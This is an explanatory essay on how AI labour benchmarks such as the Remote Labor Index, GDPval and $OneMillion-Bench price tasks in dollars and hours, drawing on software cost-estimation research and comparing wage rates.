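Press reports from the same month give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. Clark uses that figure in the AI newsletter *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before the rest could run. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Both percentages correspond to 35 successes. The current 15.8%, which also appears on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, would fit 38 successes out of 240. Most likely, evaluators ran the missing projects later and three of them passed.

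The developers changed how the AI systems worked while testing the new models. At launch, some products, such as Manus, ran on their own software, while other models worked in environments the researchers provided. The table compares those environments with the July set-up.

| | Researchers' environments, October 2025 | Set-up in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | OpenHands, or a computer-use program from Scale AI | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with computer use added |
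| Time limit for a project | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Spending limit for a project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Applications | Little relevant software installed in advance | More than 30 professional programs |
| Review before delivery | The agent's own checks, if any | A second AI agent criticises the work and the first revises it |

Some of these changes probably mattered more than others. The spending limit was rarely a problem at launch, because agents spent an average of only $2.34 per project, stopping early and handing in unfinished work. A larger budget is therefore useful only if something makes the agent keep working. The developers found that AI agents are too optimistic about their own output, and they say that adding a critic improved the results.

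More time and better software did not raise scores much on their own. The developers told Brand and Burnham that Claude Opus 4.5 already had both when it took the test, and it scored only about 4%. The choice of agent software may have had some effect. GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a screen and mouse, but those scores represent about four projects and two projects, so chance could explain the difference.

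The July results can't show how much of the rise since launch came from the models, because the developers tested only new models with the new set-up. Testing Sonnet 4.5 with it too would have helped to separate the effect of the models from that of the set-up. The comparison between the July models is more reliable. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same kind of software and the same critic, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Fable 5 had three times the spending limit, but it also needed more money to finish the same work because its prices were higher.

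Scores have risen much further since then. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects, in Anthropic's comparisons from 9 November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, both above the leading system of July. The best score has doubled roughly every three months since the Index appeared, but it cannot keep doubling for long because the maximum is 100%.

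At this level, evaluators have to decide many more close calls. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often as AI work improved, and they suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. An agreement rate of 94% would also mean much more than it did at launch, because two evaluators who each passed 41% of deliverables at random would agree only about half the time.

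### How closely each figure follows a sale

SWE-Lancer's engineering tasks come closest to the rule V = P, because each is a software job that a client advertised, priced at the payment for that job. The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, but its prices depend on what freelancers remember and, for some projects, on what they think is fair.

The checkout repair could be a task in either evaluation, but its four hours of work would be priced by the freelance payout in one and by professional wages in the other. The table is based on the assumption that a managerial task has the same price as the fix.

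| How the repair becomes a task | Dollar value | What the figure records |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer engineering task: write the fix | $200 | The client's payment for the fix |
| SWE-Lancer managerial task: choose between proposed fixes | $200 | The client's payment for the fix, although the task is to choose |
| Remote Labor Index project with a client | $200 or $180 | The developer's report of her earnings, before or after the fee |
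| Remote Labor Index project without a client | $240, for example | The developer's estimate of a fair price |

The $240 differs from the other figures because no client agreed to it. It resembles a bid, but a freelancer who bids too high loses the job or has to lower the price, and someone who names a fair price for a research project faces no such consequence. The developer might reach $240 by multiplying the four hours she remembers the repair taking by the $60 an hour she would like to charge. Her fair price would then be a wage-imputed value based on a wage she chose herself.

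## Tests that multiply expert hours by wages

The dollar values in GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, start with hours that a professional remembers, as the developer's fair price does, but the wage comes from a government survey. This method can price work that nobody sold separately. For example, a salaried analyst may write forty reports a year, and the employer knows the salary but not the cost of any one report.

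### Choosing occupations and writing tasks

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, such as manufacturing, finance, healthcare and government. They assigned every occupation to the sector where it employs the most people, then ranked the occupations in each sector by total wages (the number of workers multiplied by their average pay). An occupation can therefore rank highly because it pays well or because it employs many people. For example, a million people earning $50,000 each make $50 billion in total, while 200,000 people earning $150,000 each make $30 billion.

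The researchers wanted occupations done mostly on a computer. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had GPT-4o label each task as digital or not. They gave more weight to tasks that workers rated as relevant, important and frequent. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. The researchers chose about five qualifying occupations from each sector, 44 in all, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

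OpenAI then recruited people from these occupations to write the tasks. Applicants needed at least four years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of them, and those it accepted averaged 14 years of experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation.

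Every GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that someone else in that occupation could complete the task with the material provided. OpenAI's models also flagged tasks that seemed too simple, such as ones that looked like five minutes of work, so very short tasks are probably rarer in GDPval than in an ordinary working week.

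### From hours to dollars

The expert who submitted each task reported how long it takes in real life. Several reviewers from the same occupation independently checked the figure and corrected errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then multiplied the estimated hours by the occupation's median US hourly wage in May 2024.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measured the wages in a large survey, but the experts and reviewers estimated the hours using their own judgement. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have reported too much or too little time. Most reviewers came from the same group of experts who wrote the tasks, so they could easily share a bias, such as forgetting how long a routine job takes someone less experienced. OpenAI had no software record of how long the original work took. It used software only to record how long graders spent reviewing AI work, which averaged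 109 minutes, and used this figure to estimate how much time and money AI might save.

The values in the full set vary enormously.

| | Estimated hours | Dollar value |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.25 | $8.53 |
| 25th percentile | 2 | $70.70 |
| Median | 4 | $147.31 |
| 75th percentile | 8 | $354.12 |
| Mean | 8.63 | $391.44 |
| Largest | 605 | $32,028.70 |

A few extremely large tasks raise the mean value above the 75th percentile. All 1,320 tasks are worth about $517,000, and the most valuable one accounts for 6% of that, as much as 217 tasks of median value. If the expert overestimated the hours for that task by 10%, its value is about $2,900 too high. Such an error doesn't affect GDPval's main scores, which count every task equally, but it would affect scores weighted by dollar value.

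OpenAI published 220 of the tasks as a "gold subset", and the paper gives two sets of averages for them. In the cost analysis, the average task takes 6.7 hours (404 minutes) and is worth $361. In the summary of task characteristics, it takes 9.49 hours and is worth $398.46. The second duration is 41% longer but the second value is only 10% higher, so the two sets of estimates don't differ by a single scaling factor.

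The two averages may differ because they come from different people. The cost analysis uses times that experts reported and reviewers validated, whereas the summary may average estimates that other experts gave when rating the tasks. The subset contains about 1,480 hours of work by one average and 2,090 by the other, so anyone who quotes the amount of human work in GDPval should say which average they used.

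### Results on GDPval

Professionals from the relevant occupation graded the gold subset by reading the request and ranking two or more finished versions without being told which was the human's. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work judged at least as good as the expert's. The win rates of OpenAI's own models ranged from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Graders preferred Claude's formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

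Single verdicts are unreliable, because two experts who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time. The averages are steadier, because each model completed each task three times and three people graded each version, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders may also have recognised some of the AI work, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, although the researchers had removed model names from the file names.

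The 47.6% score on GDPval is much higher than the 2.5% that the best system reached on the Remote Labor Index at about the same time, although the median task price is similar, at about $175 in GDPval's gold subset and $200 in the Index. The Index has far more video, animation and 3D design, and GDPval's experts wrote unusually complete instructions. Brand and Burnham warn that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

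Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, runs its own version, GDPval-AA. In mid-February 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was within the margin of error. Sonnet 4.6 used 280 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) on the test, compared with 58 million for its predecessor, so part of the improvement may come from doing more work on each task. GDPval-AA ranks models by Elo scores, which can't be compared directly with the 47.6% from GDPval's launch. The ranking also predates Claude Fable 5.2.

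### Other sources for the hours

Three evaluations from 2026 also give each task a dollar value and a number of hours, but their developers got the figures in other ways. For *$OneMillion-Bench*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked senior experts to estimate the hours. *AlphaEval* started with a language model's estimates. For OmegaUse-OfficeVal, Zhou and colleagues paid people to do the tasks and timed them.

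| Evaluation | Source of the hours | Source of the wage or price | What someone measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Task writers' reports, checked by reviewers | Median US wage for the occupation | Wages |
| $OneMillion-Bench | Estimates by two or three senior experts | US wage survey and industry pay reports, or Chinese wage guidelines | Wages |
| *AlphaEval* | A language model's estimates, corrected by experts | US wage survey or Beijing salary data, with a factor for benefits | Wages |
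| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Timed work by paid annotators | Practitioners' price information for about 20% of tasks, experts' estimates for the rest | Hours |

### Senior experts' estimates

$OneMillion-Bench has 400 tasks in finance, law, healthcare, natural science and industry. Half are in a Chinese set and half are in a set that Yang and colleagues call Global. For each task, two or three senior experts in the field estimated how long it would take, and the researchers averaged their estimates.

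The US wages came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, supplemented by industry reports for highly paid professions such as medical specialists. The Chinese wages came from official guidelines and reflect pay in the largest cities. The researchers divided annual salaries by 2,080 working hours and added 30% for benefits if the source hadn't already included them. For example, a salary of $208,000 without benefits becomes $100 an hour, or $130 with benefits.

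The million dollars in the name covers only the 200 Global tasks, which are worth $1,008,370 in total. The other 200 tasks, the Chinese set, are worth ¥921,832, or about $135,000 at the exchange rate Zhou and colleagues used. The estimated hours are similar in both sets, so most of the gap comes from wages. The average healthcare task takes 22.9 hours in both sets, but it is worth $8,189 in the Global set and ¥4,380, or about $640, in the Chinese set.

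An average Global task is worth $5,042, about 13 times as much as an average GDPval task. Global tasks are estimated to take about three times as long, and higher hourly rates account for the rest of the difference. Some of the long estimates are hard to assess. One finance task asks an actuary to list four older methods of calculating life-insurance reserves, explain an accounting concept that some of them use, and describe how to estimate reserves between annual valuations. The average Global finance task is estimated to take 26.1 hours, though the estimate for this one may be lower. An actuary who had to look everything up could need days, but a specialist who already knew the methods might write the answer in an afternoon. A timed attempt would help settle the question.

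At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results, both with and without web search. A language model graded each answer against requirements written by experts and deducted points for serious mistakes. An answer passed if it earned at least 70% of the available points. Many models earned 45% to 50% of the points on average but passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Yang and colleagues had kept only tasks that several leading AI systems failed, which partly explains the low scores.

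### A language model's estimates and the experts' corrections

*AlphaEval* has 94 tasks from seven companies, including screening job applicants, choosing computer components within a budget and building mobile apps. A language model read each task and listed which professionals the task would require and how many hours each would need. The researchers told the model to estimate how long a qualified person would take to do that particular task, not the cost of building software to automate it. They then matched each role to an official occupation, looked up the wage and multiplied by the factor for benefits.

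Someone who worked in the field then reviewed the estimates. The corrections varied widely. A correction factor of 0.50 means the expert halved the hours.

| Field | What the expert did | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Set an hourly rate of ¥213 | 0.33 |
| Software | Reassessed each task, allowing for code that developers could reuse | 0.38 |
| Finance, one group of tasks | Halved every estimate | 0.50 |
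| Human resources | Assumed that screening 20 résumés takes an hour | 0.64 |
| Technology research | Cut every estimate by 20% | 0.80 |
| Finance, another group | Accepted the estimates | 1.00 |
| Finance, a third group | Raised two complex tasks by half | 1.04 |
| Healthcare | Regrouped ten tasks into three modules and estimated them again | 1.54 |

The software correction changed the total the most. The model had estimated 2,458 hours for the 11 software tasks, more than the final total of 2,420 hours for all 94 tasks. It had treated each app as a separate project, but the expert pointed out that developers would reuse components from one app in the next, which reduced the estimate to 946 hours. Without this correction, software would have made up 63% of the evaluation's hours instead of 39%, and a system's dollar total would have depended mainly on how well it built apps.

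An hours estimate for a single task depends partly on what else the person has already built. The software expert's reasoning supports the lower figure for a team that builds several of the apps. If a company orders only one, its developers may have nothing to reuse, so the original estimate could be closer to the truth.

Applying a single discount to all the model's estimates would not have corrected them, because the expert judged the healthcare estimate too low. The model estimated 86 hours for ten tasks on clinical trial schedules, and the expert raised this to 132. Moving one patient visit in these trials can change the permitted dates for every later visit, a complication the model had underestimated.

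The procurement correction is harder to interpret. The expert supplied an hourly rate, but the researchers recorded the result as a 67% cut in hours. Converting a rate into hours requires knowing the total price: at ¥213 an hour, a job takes ten hours only if it costs ¥2,130. The factor of 0.33 may reflect a different view of what the work should cost as well as how long it takes.

The experts didn't time the work either, so the factors show how much they disagreed with the model, not how wrong it was. Several corrections were also very broad. Halving every estimate in a group fixes an average that is too high, but it doesn't correct any mistakes the model made about which tasks take longest.

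After the corrections, the 94 tasks are worth between $154,000 and $231,000 at US wages. The lower figure uses the 25th-percentile wage for each occupation, and the upper figure uses the 75th. This range covers differences in pay but not uncertainty about hours, which may be larger. The software correction alone changed the total hours by a factor of 1.6, while the upper dollar figure is 1.5 times the lower one.

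The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, scored an average of 64.41 out of 100. The researchers valued its work at $110,000 to $165,000 by multiplying its score in each field by the dollar value of that field's tasks. A system that gets half the points on a $1,000 task is therefore credited with $500, although a client might refuse to pay for a half-finished app.

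### Timing the work and estimating a price

Zhou and colleagues hired 20 people to do the office tasks in OmegaUse-OfficeVal without help from a language model. At least two people did each task, and an expert checked the result. If it wasn't good enough, the worker had to revise it, and the extra time counted. If the slower of the two took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster, a third person did the task. The recorded time is the average of the two shortest valid times.

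Suppose one person finishes a task in 2 hours and another in 3. Because the slower person took 1.5 times as long, a third person tries it and needs 2.4 hours. The recorded time is the average of the two shortest times, (2 + 2.4) / 2 = 2.2 hours. If the third person had needed 4 hours, the recorded time would have stayed at 2.5 hours, the average of the first two attempts. A third attempt can lower the recorded time but never raise it, so the figures are slightly biased towards faster workers.

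The workers also had a financial reason to be quick and careful. They earned points for a task only if their first version passed the check. Each day, the top quarter of those who met the quality requirements were paid 1.5 times the base salary, and the next quarter 1.25 times. GDPval's experts face no comparable penalty for misremembering how long a task took.

Timing these people is more reliable than asking them to remember how long they took, but it doesn't show how good the work has to be. Checking every detail by hand was impractical, so the check during timing was less strict than the final grading, which used computer programs to test each requirement. Zhou and colleagues took the best human version of each task, and these versions scored an average of 27.79 out of 100, with 29% scoring zero. A client who needed every requirement met might have to pay for considerably more than the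 average of 2.32 hours. The best AI model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 17.91.

Each task has a separate price. For about 20% of the tasks, the office workers who proposed them could name a price with high confidence because they had outsourced similar work on online platforms. These figures are the closest thing to payouts in any of the four evaluations, but they are prices for similar jobs rather than records of the tasks themselves being sold.

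For the remaining 80%, three experts each estimated a market price. The researchers sorted the estimates and compared the two gaps between them. If one gap was at least twice as large as the other, they dropped the estimate farther from the middle one and averaged the remaining two. With estimates of $4, $5 and $9, the gaps are $1 and $4, so they would drop the $9 and record $4.50 instead of the plain average of $6. The rule limits the influence of one careless guess, but it would also discard the $9 if only that expert had noticed a difficult part of the task.

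The experts considered the type of occupation, the complexity of the task and typical pay, so many of their prices may be rough mental estimates of hours multiplied by wages. But Zhou and colleagues also timed the tasks, so a reader can compare each price with a separate measurement of the hours. The other three evaluations don't allow this check because their dollar values are the estimated hours multiplied by a rate.

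## What software cost estimation shows about pricing by effort

Software companies were setting prices by multiplying estimated hours by wages long before anyone did so for AI test tasks. A company that bids for a contract has to name a price before it writes the program, so it estimates the hours in advance. When the project is over, it can compare the estimate with the hours its staff recorded. Researchers have made this comparison for decades, and their results give some idea of how wrong an expert's estimate is likely to be.

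### From size to effort

Formal methods usually start with the size of the program. In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced function points, which measure size by what a program does for its users. According to IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis*, the estimator counts inputs, outputs, queries, internal files and interfaces with other systems. In an online shop, the order form is an input, the receipt is an output, a product search is a query, the customer list is an internal file and the link to the payment company is an interface. The count doesn't depend on the programming language. Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, consider the method well suited to business software but less suited to scientific and control software, where more of the work goes into internal calculations.

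The engineer Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, in 1981. He fitted it to 63 past projects to predict effort from the length of a program. For small projects by teams that know the type of work well, the basic formula is

E = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05,

where KLOC is the length in thousands of lines of code and E is the effort in person-months. For a program of 10,000 lines, 10^1.05 is about 11.2, so the estimate is about 27 person-months. At $10,000 a month, the program would cost about $270,000. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, doubling the length slightly more than doubles the effort, to about 56 person-months.

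A more detailed version of COCOMO multiplies the result by factors for the project's circumstances. The factor for programmer ability runs from 0.70 for the best to 1.42 for the weakest, so a weak team needs about twice as long as a strong one for the same program.

The formula also requires the length of a program that nobody has written yet. The Shape of Code's *Another nail for the coffin of past effort estimation research* (2021) compares the number of lines developers expected to add or modify with the number they actually did, for 2,692 tasks. The fitted curve is

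Actual = 5.9 × Estimated^0.72.

On this curve, an estimate of 10 lines corresponds to 31 actual lines, an estimate of 100 to about 160, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 850. Developers therefore tended to underestimate small changes severely and overestimate very large ones.

Even an exact line count would not determine how much effort a problem requires, because people solve the same problem with very different amounts of code. In one experiment, seven teams wrote a program to the same specification, and their versions ranged from 1,514 to 4,606 lines. COCOMO's basic formula gives 3.7 person-months for the shortest version and 11.9 for the longest, although the client would get much the same program.

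### How the formulas did on new projects

Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, tested COCOMO, a function-point model and two commercial models on 15 finished projects from a consulting firm. These were business systems averaging about 200,000 lines, and none of the models had used them as data. For each project he calculated

|estimate − actual| / actual.

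The average error ranged from 85% for the best model to 772% for the worst, and many errors were between 500% and 600%. A model with a 600% error would predict 700 person-months for a job that took 100. An underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100% on this measure, so the large averages must come from estimates that were far too high.

Kemerer then adjusted each model to the firm by fitting a straight line between its estimates and the actual effort. After this calibration, the best model explained 88% of the variation in effort. That figure is somewhat inflated, because he calibrated and tested the models on the same 15 projects and counted the lines of code after the programs were complete. Still, a model's estimates can be several times too high on every project and distinguish large projects from small ones quite well.

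The same could be true of expert hours in an AI evaluation. If the experts overestimate the hours for every task by 50%, the total dollar value is also 50% too high, but the share that a system earns stays the same. The share changes only if the experts are more wrong about some tasks than others.

Later versions of COCOMO did better, at least on the projects used to fit them. Boehm and Valerdi report that COCOMO II, fitted to 161 projects, came within 30% of the actual effort for 75% of them, and for 80% with local calibration. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016) still recommended the 2000 version to companies that can collect the data it needs. The original formula is less reliable. Refitting Boehm's data, The Shape of Code got a very different equation for small, familiar projects, so the figure of 27 person-months is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

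### How experts' estimates go wrong

Most software companies rely on experts rather than formulas to estimate effort, which is often sensible. Magne Jørgensen, a researcher at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, reviewed 16 studies that compared the two, and experts were more accurate on average in ten of them. *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) links their advantage partly to knowledge of the particular project that the models lacked.

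Experts still tend to underestimate the work. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, and that the average overrun was 30–40%. The consultancy Standish Group had reported an average cost overrun of 89%, but the other surveys don't support such a high figure.

Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe*, asked 20 professionals to estimate the hours for a project that their company had already finished but they didn't know. The project had taken about 2,400 hours. All 20 estimates were too low, ranging from 220 to 2,286 hours and averaging 1,088. The company's estimate before the project began had been 1,240 hours.

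Technical knowledge did not improve the estimates. The software developers gave the lowest ones, averaging 665 hours, while the managers responsible for contracts and customers averaged 1,487. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the developers broke the project into parts and missed some of them, whereas the managers were more likely to compare the whole project with earlier ones. When the participants discussed the project in teams of four, the average estimate rose to 1,548 hours. The study covered only one project, and another attempt at it might have taken less time, though the project's leader recalled no exceptional problems.

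The participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would include the actual effort. Only two of the 20 ranges included the actual 2,400 hours. The researchers found the same overconfidence in three real projects, where staff had given a minimum and a maximum for each of 49 activities and thought the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside that range. The ranges included the actual effort for only 21%, 33% and 44% of the activities in the three projects. In one project, the average range was 35% as wide as the estimate, or 3.5 hours for a ten-hour activity. The range for that activity would have had to be about 30 hours wide to include 90% of the outcomes.

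People seem to pay little attention to the stated level of confidence. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 programming students for ranges, telling some to be 50% sure and others 75%, 90% or 99% sure. The ranges were about as wide at 99% as at 50%, when they should have been nearly four times as wide. Professionals may also have a reason to keep their ranges narrow. One developer feared looking incompetent for giving a very wide range.

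In an overview on InfoQ, a software news site, Jørgensen advises basing ranges on the errors in past estimates. If nine out of ten earlier jobs took between 0.8 and 1.9 times as long as expected, a new estimate of 10 hours becomes a range of 8 to 19 hours. The method requires records that few companies keep. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects and found only three that had both ranges for individual activities and logs detailed enough to check those ranges.

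### The pull of a client's number

Estimators tend to move towards a number they hear from the client, even when the number is worthless. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes a seminar where software professionals estimated the same system from the same specification. One group read that the client thought 50 hours was reasonable, another read the same about 1,000 hours, and a third read nothing about the client's view. The instructions said that the client knew very little about the effort required and that participants should not let the client's expectations affect them. Most participants later claimed that the number had not affected them.

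Seminar participants have little time and nothing at stake, so Jørgensen and his colleague Stein Grimstad repeated the test in more realistic conditions. They paid 46 software companies an average of about $1,500 each to estimate five projects, and changed the project descriptions for about half of the companies, chosen at random. In one project, the changed description mentioned a preliminary budget of $10,000, enough for about 100 hours of work, and added that the client had not based it on any knowledge of the cost and would increase it if necessary.

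| Setting | Added or changed information | Estimate with it | Estimate without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Client suggests 50 hours | 99 hours | 456 hours | −78% |
| Seminar | Client suggests 1,000 hours | 555 hours | 456 hours | +22% |
| Paid companies | Client mentions a $10,000 budget | 724 hours | 956 hours | −24% |
| Paid companies | Client wants the system in three weeks | 142 hours | 214 hours | −34% |
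| Paid companies | Same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 295 hours | 330 hours | −11% |

The seminar figures are averages and the company figures are medians. A low number from the client affected companies doing paid work much less than people at a seminar, but it still reduced the companies' estimated hours by about a quarter. Aranda (2011), reviewing the published study in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, adds that many of the effects were too small to be statistically significant. Jørgensen and Grimstad, in *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, conclude that companies largely ignored irrelevant information, such as the length of the document. Relevant but misleading information, such as an unrealistic deadline, could still have a large effect.

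The wording of a task can have a similar influence. In *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*, Jørgensen reports that estimates for the same work were much lower when the client called it a "minor extension" than when the client called it new functionality.

Experts who estimate the hours for test tasks often see a number first too. GDPval's reviewers checked a figure that the task's writer had supplied, and *AlphaEval*'s experts corrected a language model's estimates. Nobody has tested whether seeing those figures biased the experts, but the software experiments suggest their corrections may have been too small. Jørgensen found that warning people about the effect is much less useful than removing the misleading information. An evaluator could therefore have reviewers write down their own estimates before showing them anyone else's.

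Experienced estimators also disagreed widely in the trial with paid companies. Their estimates for the project with the three-week deadline ranged from 17 to 1,160 hours, with the middle half between 134 and 347. If experts disagree nearly as much about test tasks, averaging two or three estimates, as $OneMillion-Bench does, will leave considerable error in the hours for any one task.

### The winner's curse

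Choosing the cheapest offer leads to underestimates even when the bidders are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse and usually describe it in auctions, where the highest bid wins. Thaler (1988) recounts an experiment in which people bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. They valued the jars at $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01, because the person who overestimated a jar the most was likely to win it. When companies compete for a software contract, the lowest bid has the advantage, so the winner is likely to have underestimated the work.

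Suppose a job would take any freelancer 100 hours, and each bidder is equally likely to estimate 80, 100 or 120 hours, so the average estimate is correct. If all bidders charge the same hourly rate and the client takes the lowest bid, the winning estimate depends on how many people bid.

| Number of bidders | Chance that the lowest estimate is too low | Average lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 100 hours |
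| 2 | 56% | 91 hours |
| 5 | 87% | 83 hours |
| 10 | 98% | 80 hours |

In practice, some low bids come from people who really are faster. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula that allows for this:

expected shortfall = (1 − ρ × s) × (1 − w).

Here ρ is the correlation between the bidders' estimated and actual hours, s is the spread of the actual hours divided by the spread of the estimates, and w is the chosen estimate divided by the average estimate. The result is a share of the average estimate. In Jørgensen's example, ρ is 0.6, s is 0.5 and the client picks a bid at half the average, so the shortfall is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. If the average estimate is 100 hours, the winner has promised to do the job in 50 but will need about 85, which is still faster than the average bidder.

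Jørgensen also invited 35 companies to bid a fixed price for the same program and hired four of them. The three he chose at least partly on price needed 130–174% more than they had estimated. The company he chose mainly for its competence overran by 15%, but its price was more than seven times the lowest of the four. Four companies are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

A larger dataset supports the same conclusion. Jørgensen examined records from vWorker, a freelance marketplace for small software jobs, and kept the 111,487 projects that had competing bids and cost at least $100. Among equally skilled freelancers, projects failed about 9% more often when clients chose a bid 25% below the average than when they chose one at the average price. A quarter of the clients chose bids at least 34% below the average.

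The winner's curse can therefore affect payouts as well as estimates. If a freelancer wins a fixed-price job by underestimating it and the client doesn't agree to pay more, the payout is too low for the hours the job took. An evaluation that uses the payout would understate the task's size. The distortion is probably weaker on platforms like the one Stanton and Thomas studied, where clients rarely hired the cheapest applicants.

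Selection may also explain part of the average overrun of 30–40%. Companies are more likely to approve and win projects with low estimates, so projects with realistic estimates may never begin and so be missing from the statistics. *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* (Jørgensen, 2013) used a statistical model and an experiment with professionals to show that this effect could account for much of the overrun.

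### What carries over to test tasks

An evaluator shouldn't simply add 30–40% to the hours in GDPval or $OneMillion-Bench to correct for optimism. The experts weren't competing to name the lowest figure, so the winner's curse doesn't apply to their estimates. The tasks are also much shorter than most software projects, with a median of 4 hours in GDPval. Earlier studies cited by Jørgensen and colleagues found that people typically underestimated large software tasks and overestimated small ones, so the hours for short test tasks could just as well be too high.

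Test tasks also involve less guesswork than newly proposed programs. When someone first proposes a program, the client hasn't decided exactly what it should do, and Boehm judged that an estimate at that stage could be off by a factor of four in either direction. He put the range at a factor of 1.5 once there is a full specification of what the program must do. A GDPval task comes with its request and reference files, so GDPval's experts start with a description at least as clear.

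The people estimating a task may already have done the work, as the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had. People who recall finished work don't have to foresee problems. The experts for $OneMillion-Bench estimated how long a task would take, which is closer to a software forecast. People also estimate their own work more accurately than someone else's, although the person who wrote a task may be faster at it than a typical professional.

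Several of the known errors remain. People who estimate test tasks seldom learn how wrong they were, just as most of the companies that Jørgensen and colleagues examined couldn't check their ranges. Errors that vary randomly from task to task mostly cancel out in a total. If 220 tasks of equal size each have a typical independent error of 50%, the typical error in the total is only about 3%. But if all the experts are 30% too optimistic, the total is 30% too low however many tasks there are.

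Picking the largest estimates creates the winner's curse in reverse. GDPval's experts estimated that the longest of its 1,320 tasks takes 605 hours. Even if they are right on average, that figure is more likely too high than too low, because overestimating a task moves it up the list. An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that experts consider long will collect overestimates for the same reason.

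Kemerer's calibration suggests a fairly cheap remedy. Suppose an evaluator picks 20 of an evaluation's 200 tasks at random and pays professionals to do them. If the experts estimated 100 hours for those 20 tasks and the professionals take 130, the evaluator can multiply the estimated hours for the whole set by 1.3. With only 20 tasks, the correction would be rough, especially if one or two are very long, and it wouldn't show which of the other 180 estimates are wrong. The correction would also replace the experts' idea of a typical worker with the speed of the particular people hired.

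## Whose wage to use

The value of the same hours can vary widely with the wage used. A typical web developer, paid the median wage, would earn $178 for the four-hour checkout repair. At the top tenth's wage, the repair comes to $312, which is closer to what a client would need to offer someone at the top of the profession.

### The question each rate answers

The right rate depends on who would do the work without an AI system and who would pay for it. In the table, the agency's rate of $100 an hour and the overseas freelancer's rate of $15 an hour are invented. The full employment cost is the median wage plus 46% for benefits.

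| Rate | Question it answers | Four-hour repair |
|---|---|---|
| Median wage for the occupation | What does a typical employee earn for these hours? | $178 |
| Full employment cost | What does an employer pay for these hours? | $260 |
| Highly paid expert's wage | What would replacing this particular expert cost in wages? | $312 |
| Freelance rate | What does a client pay one independent worker? | $200 |
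| Agency rate | What does a client pay a firm to take responsibility for the result? | $400 |
| Freelance rate in a lower-wage country | What does a client pay if they hire abroad? | $60 |

The wage shows how much of workers' pay is at stake, but an employer deciding between an AI system and an additional employee needs the full cost of employing that person. Even that figure can overstate the immediate savings. If an AI system does four hours of a salaried developer's weekly work, the company still pays her full salary and health insurance, and it doesn't benefit from the freed hours until it reduces its staff or finds her other useful work.

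The usual allowance for benefits is probably too low. Yang and colleagues base their multiplier of 1.3 on US figures in which benefits are 31% of the total cost of employment. As a share of wages, they are 46%, so the multiplier should be about 1.46. *AlphaEval* adopted the 1.3 multiplier for its US values. With the higher multiplier, its 94 tasks would be worth about $172,000 to $259,000 instead of $154,000 to $231,000. The 46% is an average for all civilian workers, and the figure for highly paid specialists may differ.

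An agency's rate has to cover the developer's pay, managers, sales staff and the cost of redoing work that a client rejects. The client may be able to get the same developer by hiring her directly, but the agency can send someone else if she falls ill.

The difference between a professional's pay and a firm's fee can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Brand and Burnham suggest that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average project in the Remote Labor Index, which cost $632.60. The lawyer's rate would have to be more than $316 an hour, which is plausible for a law firm's bill. But Yang and colleagues value legal work in their Global set at an average of $243 an hour, based on what lawyers cost to employ. At that rate, two hours cost $486, less than the average project.

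### The client's country or the worker's

A client who would otherwise employ someone locally should use local wages to estimate its savings from AI. If the client would otherwise hire a freelancer in another country, the savings depend on what that freelancer charges. A US company that replaces a $15-an-hour freelancer with an AI system doesn't save a US salary.

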